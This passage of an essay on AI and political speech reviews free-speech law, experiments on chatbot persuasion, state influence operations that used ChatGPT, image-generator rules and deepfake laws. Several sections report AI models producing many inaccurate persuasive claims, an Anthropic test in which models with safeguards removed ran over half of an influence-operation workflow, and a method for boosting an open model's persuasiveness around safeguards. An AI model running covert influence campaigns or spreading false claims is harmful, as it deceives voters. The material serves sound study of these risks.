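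Two law professors told Platformer that the companies would have a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not threaten insurers to suppress the National Rifle Association's advocacy. Likewise, Bailey could enforce consumer law but could not use it to threaten companies over opinions about the president. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* notes that he never sued, and he has since left office.

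But one of the professors, Evelyn Douek, also observed that the legal rule matters little if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. A developer that received such a letter might quietly train its model to stop ranking politicians. To users, this would look like the developer's own editorial decision, and few would learn that an official had prompted it.

The federal government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires models bought by federal agencies to be free from "top-down ideological bias". In December the White House budget office issued guidance on writing this requirement into contracts. R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* acknowledges that a buyer differs from a regulator, but objects that the order's terms are vague enough to let officials influence how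 companies handle ideology. An agency may reasonably want a neutral model for its own staff, but the danger is that a developer will change the model it sells to everyone else to keep the contract.

On 11 June 2026, Rep. Harriet Hageman introduced a bill that would let citizens sue federal employees who coerce or even "encourage" an AI provider to alter its outputs, or to deny someone access, because of viewpoint. Her announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), cites Trump's order with approval. Because it covers encouragement, the bill goes beyond *Vullo*, which concerned coercion. It would not reach state officials such as Bailey, but it might reach a federal official who enforced the order by asking a company to remove a supposed left-wing slant.

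Colorado's dispute with xAI could affect refusals more directly, although the state's law mainly covers decisions such as hiring and lending. The law requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but exempts systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the exemption favours one side of a political debate and that training a model is an exercise of editorial judgment, as Barthold also argues.

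If a court accepted that second argument in full, developers could challenge almost any law about what their models must write or refuse. The argument is persuasive for a model's answer to a question about affirmative action, but much less so for a score that a bank uses to reject a loan application, because such a score has little in common with an editorial.

The court may not rule on it for some time. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order shields developers from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. xAI is to renew its challenge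 within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). The draft replacement that Rocky Mountain Voice describes would take effect in January 2027 and would have little to do with what a chatbot may write about politics, since it concentrates on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by AI decisions.

### The legal position in three countries

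US law is fairly clear that a state cannot make a newspaper print a candidate's reply. It is also fairly clear that a state cannot use, or threaten to use, unrelated powers to punish opinions it dislikes. A law requiring models to refuse all requests for campaign speeches would almost certainly be struck down, because it would restrict the people who want to give and hear them. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) argues that current doctrine protects even harmful AI output in most cases, but criticises where that doctrine has led. Legislatures have more power to require a refusal when the user's purpose is unlawful, such as tricking voters with a false polling date, and several states have tried to extend that power to deepfakes.

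Courts have not yet tested whether a developer could resist a law that required its model to help with political persuasion. A court would first have to decide whether the model's text, or the decision to withhold it, is the developer's own expression. The answer may depend on whether the model refused under a written rule or by accident, and on whether it was asked to write a speech or check its spelling. A city that bans discrimination based on political affiliation could already raise the issue by acting on one campaign's complaint.

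Britain and Canada give legislatures more freedom. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, although they must interpret it compatibly with human rights where possible, as Hale did with Northern Ireland's discrimination law. Canadian judges can strike down laws, but the Charter allows reasonable limits on expression.

Both countries also accept limits on some people's speech so that others can be heard, an aim that Kagan rejected in *Moody*. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld limits on election spending by outside groups, partly to stop the wealthy from drowning out everyone else. Britain bans paid political advertising on television for similar reasons, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld that ban in 2013. A law requiring models to treat rival parties alike would therefore have a better chance of surviving in either country than in Texas.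 Canadian and British courts would still have to decide how far *Ashers* and *Brockie*, which concerned a family bakery and a small printer, protect a company that serves millions of people.

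## What AI persuasion adds that a press or a wire did not

Britain bans paid political advertising on television partly because television is believed to be unusually persuasive. By contrast, a telegraph wire did not make a telegram more convincing, and a good printer did not improve a pamphlet's reasoning, so judges could attribute a message's persuasiveness to the customer. An AI model may itself make a message more persuasive. If it does so to a large degree, its developer has a reason to refuse that printers did not have.

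A model could add better arguments, messages tailored to the reader, live conversation or lower costs. Each would justify a different limit, so the right limit depends on which the evidence supports.

### The two main sets of experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to move them towards a set position, then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and models told to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

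*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI persuasion in real elections. About 6,500 people in the United States, Canada and Poland exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates or, in Massachusetts, for one side of a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the 2024 US presidential race, the models moved preferences by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that effect remained after six weeks. The effects in Canada and Poland were close to 10 points. On the ballot measure, strong opponents moved by nearly 15 points.

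David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Most Americans had presumably heard more about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than about psychedelics. If familiarity explains the difference, a model is more likely to change minds about a local rent cap than about a president.

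### More claims rather than better ones

A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with 56 elite debaters and with professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

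The gap seems to come from the length and speed of the models' replies rather than their eloquence. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while a model's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

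A current model is therefore something like a very good advocate who writes instantly and never runs out of material. That skill is a weak reason for the model to refuse requests for political persuasion, just as it would be a weak reason for a debating coach to refuse to help.

The accuracy of the claims is more troubling. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, that figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. When told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, so a typical participant would have read nine or more inaccurate claims in a few minutes.

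The falsehoods don't seem to be what makes AI persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Readers can't be relied on to catch them, either. In the 2026 study, whether participants felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

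These findings favour checking claims over refusing requests. If made-up claims don't make a message more persuasive, an honest campaign loses little when a model leaves out claims it can't support, whereas a refusal also deprives it of sound arguments. Checking would also prevent many libels that the user never asked for.

But Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai describe this as persuasion exploiting "imbalances in what the models ‘know’". Whatever the cause, a developer that refused requests its model tended to answer inaccurately would turn away more right-leaning users than left-leaning ones because of the model's errors.

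### What tailoring adds

OpenAI's hard rule against manipulating specific people or groups is based on the assumption that tailoring makes a message more powerful. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars agreed such targeting persuades, though some disputed it.

In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages to each participant. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The others also used details such as age, gender and party in training. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they stopped models from personalising, which made no significant difference in Canada or Poland. Stopping the models from using facts cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

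People reveal a lot about themselves in a conversation, so even a model given no information about a participant can adapt as it goes. These experiments therefore mostly measure what having that information in advance adds. Studies of single messages avoid this problem, but they don't clearly favor tailoring either. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 people's details and found no statistically significant difference between its tailored and untailored messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. But Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI*, reported an advantage for advertisements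 matched to readers' personalities.

So a rule against honest tailoring prevents little persuasion. OpenAI forbids the letter urging 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, but a letter addressed to everyone would probably persuade them about as well. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the user then loses little persuasive power by writing the general version. But that version tells readers less about how the policy affects people like them, which they also want to know.

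### Conversation and cost

Live conversation adds more. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by a model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, so less than a page of text could produce most of the effect. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, but the 2025 result is more convincing because the samples were much larger.

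AI also lets campaigns mass-produce conversation, which they could never do before. The median chat in the 2026 study of debaters lasted 14 minutes. A campaign that wanted a chat of that length with each of 5,000 voters would need nearly 1,170 hours of canvassers' time, more than six months' work for one person. A model could hold all of them in an evening. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of campaigns already using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, including a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

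Low cost can help the weaker side too. A tenants' group that could never afford canvassers can now use AI to answer every question about a rent cap, and so can the landlords' association, which could already pay people to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about small charities and activists. A developer that adopts a refusal policy is deciding which positions its models will argue for, and they warn that if everyone comes to rely on the same few models, developers could tilt a contest through such decisions.

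### From a measured shift to votes

A shift on a survey scale is not a vote, but a rough conversion shows what matters most. Suppose a campaign texts *N* people who are going to vote, and a share *r* of them hold a full conversation with its model. Suppose the conversation makes a share *d* switch sides, and a share *k* of those switches last until election day. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

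2 × *N* × *r* × *d* × *k*.

In this example, *N* is 100,000, and the values for *d* (0.029) and *k* (0.34) come from the American experiment. Using 0.029 for *d* assumes that a 2.9-point shift in preference means 2.9 voters in every hundred change sides. That probably overstates the effect, because someone can come to like a candidate slightly more and still vote for the other. The 2% used below for *r* is a guess.

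| Assumptions | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| 2% converse, six weeks before the vote | 39 votes |
| 2% converse, the day before, with no fading | 116 votes |
| 2% converse, six weeks before, with a Canadian-sized effect of 10 points | 136 votes |
| Everyone converses, six weeks before | 1,972 votes |

Thirty-nine votes could decide a council seat but would rarely decide anything larger. Nearly 2,000 might well decide a congressional race, but no campaign gets every voter to chat with its software. The number of votes gained depends mostly on how many people will give the chatbot their attention. The experimenters paid participants for theirs, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain demanding political conversations outside a survey. Conversation is only about 50% more persuasive than a short text, so a campaign does better with the text if it reaches twice as many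 people as the chatbot would.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to people who had talked with a model or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that used a model in the spring would have little of that effect left by November unless it kept talking to the same voters, and a second or third conversation may not work as well as the first.

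Whether changed attitudes lead to changed behaviour is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with 14,779 people and found that models could get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the effects on attitudes and on actions were not correlated, and giving people lots of information, which works best for changing opinions, was the least effective way to get them to act. In the 2026 comparison with canvassers, participants could donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a model raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. These results show that AI can change more than survey answers, but also that the table could overstate or understate the effects on behaviour.

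Rival campaigns would offset some of the effect. In the American experiment, models shifted voters toward both Harris and Trump, so if both sides contacted the same voters, much of the shift would cancel out, as it does with advertising. That requires both sides to have access. A model that argued for the rent cap but refused to argue against it would shift the result more than one that helped both sides.

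The results of the US midterms in November 2026 cannot alone show how large the effect of AI persuasion is, because a campaign that used AI and won a close race might have won without it. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its model contacted and compare their votes or turnout with everyone else's. It would then have good reason to keep the answer from its opponents.

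### Influence operations outside the laboratory

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. The Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. They also spread forged recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one from the anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied this.

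The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Those scores show that AI-assisted operations can reach large audiences, which had been open to doubt, but not that anyone changed their mind, since a government may deny a rumour even if few people believe it.

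AI's part in this success was modest. The centre's unwitting employees wrote most of its material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The campaigns reached readers because real researchers and editors passed their material on. In 2024, Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, had told reporters that AI let such groups produce more but did not solve their main problem, distribution (reported by LAist). The Iranian comments that hardly anyone answered fit that description well.

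A model might eventually handle distribution too. In April 2026 Anthropic reported its first test of whether models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without a person prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The test measures how much labour a model could save, not whether it changes opinions, since the content it produces may reach nobody. But labour limits what groups running influence operations can do, and later models will probably need less direction.

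### How much one developer's refusal prevents

People who run influence operations seek help from more than one AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that banned groups increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. One of them, which OpenAI called "Stop News", had returned after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how the group also made videos with other companies' tools and posted them on YouTube. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which evidently did not depend on help from any one model.

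People can avoid a refusal even more easily by using a model with published weights. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that can run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They concluded that people with modest resources could get around the safeguards on the largest models.

The researchers' method still depended on a big developer. At each turn the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations. An amateur doesn't have data like this, and OpenAI could have refused the training job. A strong open model could probably pick the replies today, though, so the main obstacles are a lack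 of data and skill.

A refusal therefore mostly stops people who have neither an engineer nor much persistence. Among ordinary campaigns, it leaves the poorly funded candidate without help while the well-funded one switches models. Refusing to write fake comments is still worthwhile because it doesn't disadvantage any honest candidate.

### What the evidence changes for the test requests

The candidate's speech looks no more worrying than before. A model writes about as persuasively as a skilled person at the same length, and a speech is the same length whoever writes it. The one new concern is that the model may fill the speech with inaccurate claims, which the candidate will repeat in public, so the model should flag any claims it can't support.

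The letter to the neighbour is harder to judge from the experiments, which tested tailoring to traits such as age, party and personality. The letter exploits one man's insecurities with help from someone who knows him, so the small average gain from tailoring doesn't show that it would fail. But playing on a person's weaknesses to get his vote is wrong even when he sees through it, so the objection to the letter doesn't depend on whether it would work.

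The evidence weakens the objection to tailoring each of the 5,000 campaign texts to a voter's file. If every recipient read the text and tailoring added 0.43 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 22 more supporters than with a generic text, before the effect faded. The texts become more worrying if voters can reply and a model answers, because conversation is more persuasive and a shortage of canvassers would no longer limit it. The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's ban on chatbots that talk to voters better than its ban on writing campaign emails. Even so, a chatbot that identifies itself and its sponsor and checks its facts is hard to distinguish morally from a well-briefed volunteer.

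The ease of generating text does the most damage in the case of the 200 comments from invented residents. They don't need persuasive arguments, because their effect comes from their number. In 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that had posted comments claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills. On social media such comments usually get little attention. But a council that invites comments on a planning application has already promised to read them, so they hardly face the problem of reaching an audience, which defeats most influence operations.

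## Political pictures, from caricature to forged photographs

Governments have often feared pictures more than words, partly because people can take in a picture at a glance. EBSCO's *Caricature and Censorship* notes that France stopped requiring official approval for printed text in 1822 but, with interruptions, required it for drawings until 1881.

### Why France censored drawings longer than words

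One interruption followed the revolution of 1830, which put Louis-Philippe on the throne. He let journalists publish freely at first and, according to Maison de Balzac's *La censure*, political cartoons flourished. In June 1831 *La Caricature*, a weekly founded by Charles Philipon, printed his drawing of the king as a plasterer covering up the promises of the revolution. Prosecutors charged Philipon with insulting the king.

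*La Caricature 1830-1835 (deel II)*, a Dutch history of the paper, describes Philipon's defence. He said he had meant to criticise the political system that the king stood for, not the king himself. He sketched the king in court and asked the judges whether they condemned the sketch, and they said no. He then made further sketches that turned the king's head, which was somewhat pear-shaped, into a pear. He argued that if the judges punished resemblance, they would have to punish the pear as well. They convicted him anyway, and pears soon appeared on walls all over Paris. An AI developer that blocks pictures of a named politician has the same problem, because its filter will miss a symbol like the pear unless it also blocks ordinary pictures of pears.

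In July 1835 Giuseppe Fieschi fired a battery of gun barrels at the king's procession, killing 18 people. The September laws that followed required approval before publication for every drawing, but not for text. The constitution of 1830 had promised that censorship would never return, so ministers had to explain why drawings were different. They argued that the promise protected opinions, whereas a drawing appealed to the eyes and came closer to inciting an act. Officials also worried that caricatures reached people who couldn't read.

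Neither reason is good. A newspaper could call for the king's removal more clearly than a drawing of him as a pear could. For a labourer who couldn't read, a print in a shop window might be the only political comment he could follow, which is a reason to protect it.

*La Caricature* closed in 1835, and its artists turned to mocking the greed and pettiness of the middle class (Dobek, 2023, *French Social and Political Caricature during the July Monarchy*). Philipon's other paper, *Le Charivari*, carried on. When the censors banned its print for 4 November too late for the printer to replace it, the paper ran a sarcastic note from Philipon instead (reproduced in *Censorship commented by Philipon*, 2007). Printers had reason to be careful because they could lose their licences under prior censorship (*Of Pears and Kings*, The Public Domain Review).

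In an 1880 debate quoted in *Nineteenth-Century French Political Censorship*, the deputy Robert Mitchell complained that drawings that displeased the government were "always forbidden", while those it liked filled the bookshop windows. This is unsurprising, since officials who judge pictures by their power will probably find hostile ones the most powerful. But nobody in 1835 seriously claimed that a caricature might deceive people, because everyone could see that an artist had drawn it.

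### A wax figure and a parody

A picture can convey a false accusation. In 1893 Alfred Monson stood trial in Scotland for murdering his pupil, and the jury returned "not proven", a verdict that acquits without declaring the accused innocent. Madame Tussauds then exhibited a wax figure of him, with a gun, close to its Chamber of Horrors. In *Monson v. Tussauds* (1894), the English Court of Appeal accepted that a wax figure, like a caricature, could be a libel. A jury later awarded Monson one farthing, the smallest coin in circulation.

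The figure looked like Monson and its label gave his name, but the accusation came from its surroundings. Readers may also understand Request 5, the cartoon of a senator pocketing a bribe, to mean that the senator takes bribes. If that is false, the cartoon can defame the senator much as a sentence could.

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine added in small print that the advertisement was not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the story, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

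The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the damages award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that political cartoons often work by being unfair, and that jurors asked to punish "outrageous" ones would judge by their own tastes. He held that to win damages, a public figure must show a false statement of fact, made with actual malice. A developer that tells its model to avoid "offensive" pictures of politicians gives it the standard that Rehnquist thought jurors couldn't apply fairly.

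### Comment and forged evidence

Someone who sees the cartoon of the bribe knows that an artist made it. To conclude that the senator is corrupt, the viewer has to trust the artist or already know something about the senator. A photograph seems to require much less trust, because the viewer assumes that a camera was in the room. Because of that assumption, the photorealistic picture in request 6 looks to the voter like independent evidence, when its only source is the person who ordered it.

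A picture is forged evidence if it shows real people doing something they did not do and an ordinary viewer could mistake it for a genuine record. This test doesn't depend on how powerful or insulting the picture is, or on whom it helps.

A picture can be fabricated even if the accusation it makes is true, just as a police officer who plants a knife on a guilty man has fabricated evidence. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes advertisements in Georgia's 2026 Senate race that showed the Democrat Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, to mock his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. Even if that spending was real, no camera filmed those treatments.

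The same test works for words. An invented quotation is a forged record of what a candidate said, so a model should decline to write one for a leaflet. Pictures don't need a stricter rule than words, but they break this one more easily because a realistic picture looks like a record even if its maker never says it is.

A model should therefore draw the cartoon, unless the user says he made up the bribe. If asked for the photorealistic version, it should decline and offer the cartoon instead. OpenAI adopted a similar approach in October 2026. Its image generator now draws scenes of election interference, and pictures that may discourage voting, as cartoons so that viewers are less likely to mistake them for documentary evidence. A cartoon of officials burning ballots can still spread a false rumour, and OpenAI's bans on election interference still apply to cartoons.

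### Harder cases

Some photorealistic pictures deceive nobody. The Texas Tribune (2026) found an AI-generated advertisement that showed Donald Trump as a baby, and a video from Senator John Cornyn that showed Representative Wesley Hunt as a show dog. The Hunt video didn't disclose the use of AI, but disclosure was hardly necessary, because the video was obviously absurd and, unlike a label, the absurdity can't be cropped out.

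An advertisement from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas is harder to judge. It showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon and saying, "In the beginning God was non-binary". The scene is ridiculous but physically possible, and Talarico did say in 2021 that God is non-binary. A viewer who half remembers that remark may think the advertisement shows another real one. The test should be whether someone who barely knows the politician could believe the scene. By that test, a model may depict Hunt in a dog show but should offer the Bible scene only as a cartoon.

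Ordinary labels are easier to lose. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire online, published a mock campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was one. In Pennsylvania, an advertisement for Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, showed an artificial Governor Josh Shapiro announcing that AI had made the advertisement. In the next sentence he boasted of having fast-tracked data centres after their backers gave him $5 million in contributions. If someone cut the first sentence, the video would appear to show Shapiro confessing to something close to bribery.

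A developer should judge a picture by how it will look without its caption. This somewhat limits satirists, since a joke can be funnier when it looks real. But they can still make the joke as a drawing, because its style shows that it isn't a photograph even when the caption is gone.

A candidate who asks for flattering pictures of herself consents to the use of her face, so the issue is whether the pictures mislead voters. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reports that many candidates seem to be using AI to improve their own image. Softening the light or tidying her jacket is no more than portrait photographers have always done. But a realistic picture of her filling sandbags during a flood that she spent at home is forged evidence in her favour. A model can improve her portrait, or draw her as a superhero, without inventing a record of public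 service.

### How image developers' rules have moved

Early rules for image generators mostly concerned faces. In March 2024 the image generator Midjourney blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said "I don’t really care about political speech" and that he didn't want to spend all his time policing it, PBS reported in *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*.

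GZERO's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that, just before the block, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested popular image generators. They produced election disinformation in 41% of its attempts overall, and in 65% of those with Midjourney. One picture showed Trump in a jail cell, and another showed discarded ballots in a rubbish container. After the block, Midjourney refused GZERO's request for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands.

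Blocking the two politicians' faces would stop the jail cell picture, but also the handshake and every cartoon of either man. It would not stop the picture of the ballots, which shows no politician. The block is cheap to run, which may matter to a small company, but it does little to separate forgeries from other pictures.

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still forbid pictures "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". They also class inflammatory images of public figures as offensive content, a rule that Philipon's weekly caricatures would have broken. Another clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, forbids intentionally misleading people about an image's nature or source. Only this clause would prohibit the forged photograph of the senator but allow the cartoon.

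OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E 3, declined requests for public figures by name. The company relaxed this in March 2025, when it released a much more capable generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported that the new generator could produce photorealistic pictures and transform ones that users uploaded. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained that the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* noted that filters remained for extreme propaganda and for inappropriate photorealistic pictures, especially of public figures.

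OpenAI also let public figures opt out of appearing in its pictures. That is sensible for realistic images, but a politician shouldn't be able to opt out of caricature, as Louis-Philippe would have done.

OpenAI's rules, in force since 20 November 2026, come close to the right distinction. They forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which covers the forged photograph but not the cartoon. But the company also limits scaled campaign messaging, including visual assets, so a campaign that wanted to use the cartoon in its advertisements would be barred by that rule instead.

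OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the company enforces its image rules. A language model checks the request first. A second model examines any uploaded images along with the text, then inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts meant to elicit forbidden images. On the political prompts, the main model let a forbidden picture through 0.35% of the time, compared with 1.06% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

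The filters can also fail by blocking legitimate cartoons, and those results don't measure how often that happens. In a note on the same tests, OpenAI lists both religious satire and fabricated depictions of real people as things to guard against, though only the fabricated depictions have much to do with deception.

The previous version's results support offering an alternative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, before filtering, 22% of the pictures made from such prompts broke the rules. The share was 6.7% in a mode that reasons before generating a picture, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures.

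Google has also come to rely less on blocking faces. When Gemini resumed generating images of people in August 2024, after the controversy over its historical images, Google excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. Later versions can depict well-known people. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI forbids impersonating someone to deceive, and allows exceptions for artistic and educational work.

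xAI started with far fewer limits. Grok gained image generation in August 2024, and users immediately made realistic fakes of Harris and Trump. The company tightened its rules on pictures of real people in January 2026, but in response to an outcry over sexualised images, and it had still published no clear election policy that June.

### Laws against election deepfakes

No US federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political advertisements. Solender counts four states that prohibit some uses of deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) in such ads and 27 more that require disclosure. Disclaimers are the most common requirement, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley.

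Kohls's video of Harris prompted California to pass two stricter laws. One, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" election content in the 120 days before a vote and let anyone who received such content sue. The law exempted satire only if the satirist labelled it. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) because California had not chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. He observed that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

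In August 2025 Mendez struck the law down for good. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reports his finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. The law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate, but not flattering ones. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers, the law was also too vague about what counted as electoral harm. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mendez as writing that the government "may not dictate the canon of comedy".

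The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove such content. Mendez held that Section 230 overrode it (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A developer whose model made the fake would have a much weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a platform that only hosts it.

Minnesota's 2023 ban on spreading deepfakes to influence an election has lasted longer, mainly for procedural reasons. X challenged it in 2025. The judge put X's constitutional claims on hold because another case raised the same claims, but let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025)). In December she rejected X's request for an early ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). FindLaw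 adds that she thought X was unlikely to spread deepfakes with the recklessness the law requires.

In February 2026, State Representative Mary Franson, who brought the other challenge, lost a request to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that she had waited 16 months to ask. None of these rulings settled whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional.

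The First Amendment doesn't stop a developer from refusing what California tried to ban, but Mendez's objections are still useful in deciding what to refuse. A rule against pictures that may harm a candidate's prospects would cover any good cartoon attacking a candidate, whereas a rule against forged records would allow cartoons and cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones.

The European Union relies on labels. Under its AI Act, developers must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Disclosure on obvious satire need not spoil the work, which avoids the problem with California's full-screen label. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 (Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), though generative systems already on the market had a grace period, which ended on 2 December (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).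 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*).

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads.

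By September, an earlier count in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified 164 advertisements that AI had generated or enhanced, 69% of which carried no AI disclaimer. The researchers partly relied on disclaimers to find these advertisements, so the true share without one may well be higher. The total includes harmless uses, such as an advertisement for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, that showed the Tooth Fairy running out of money.

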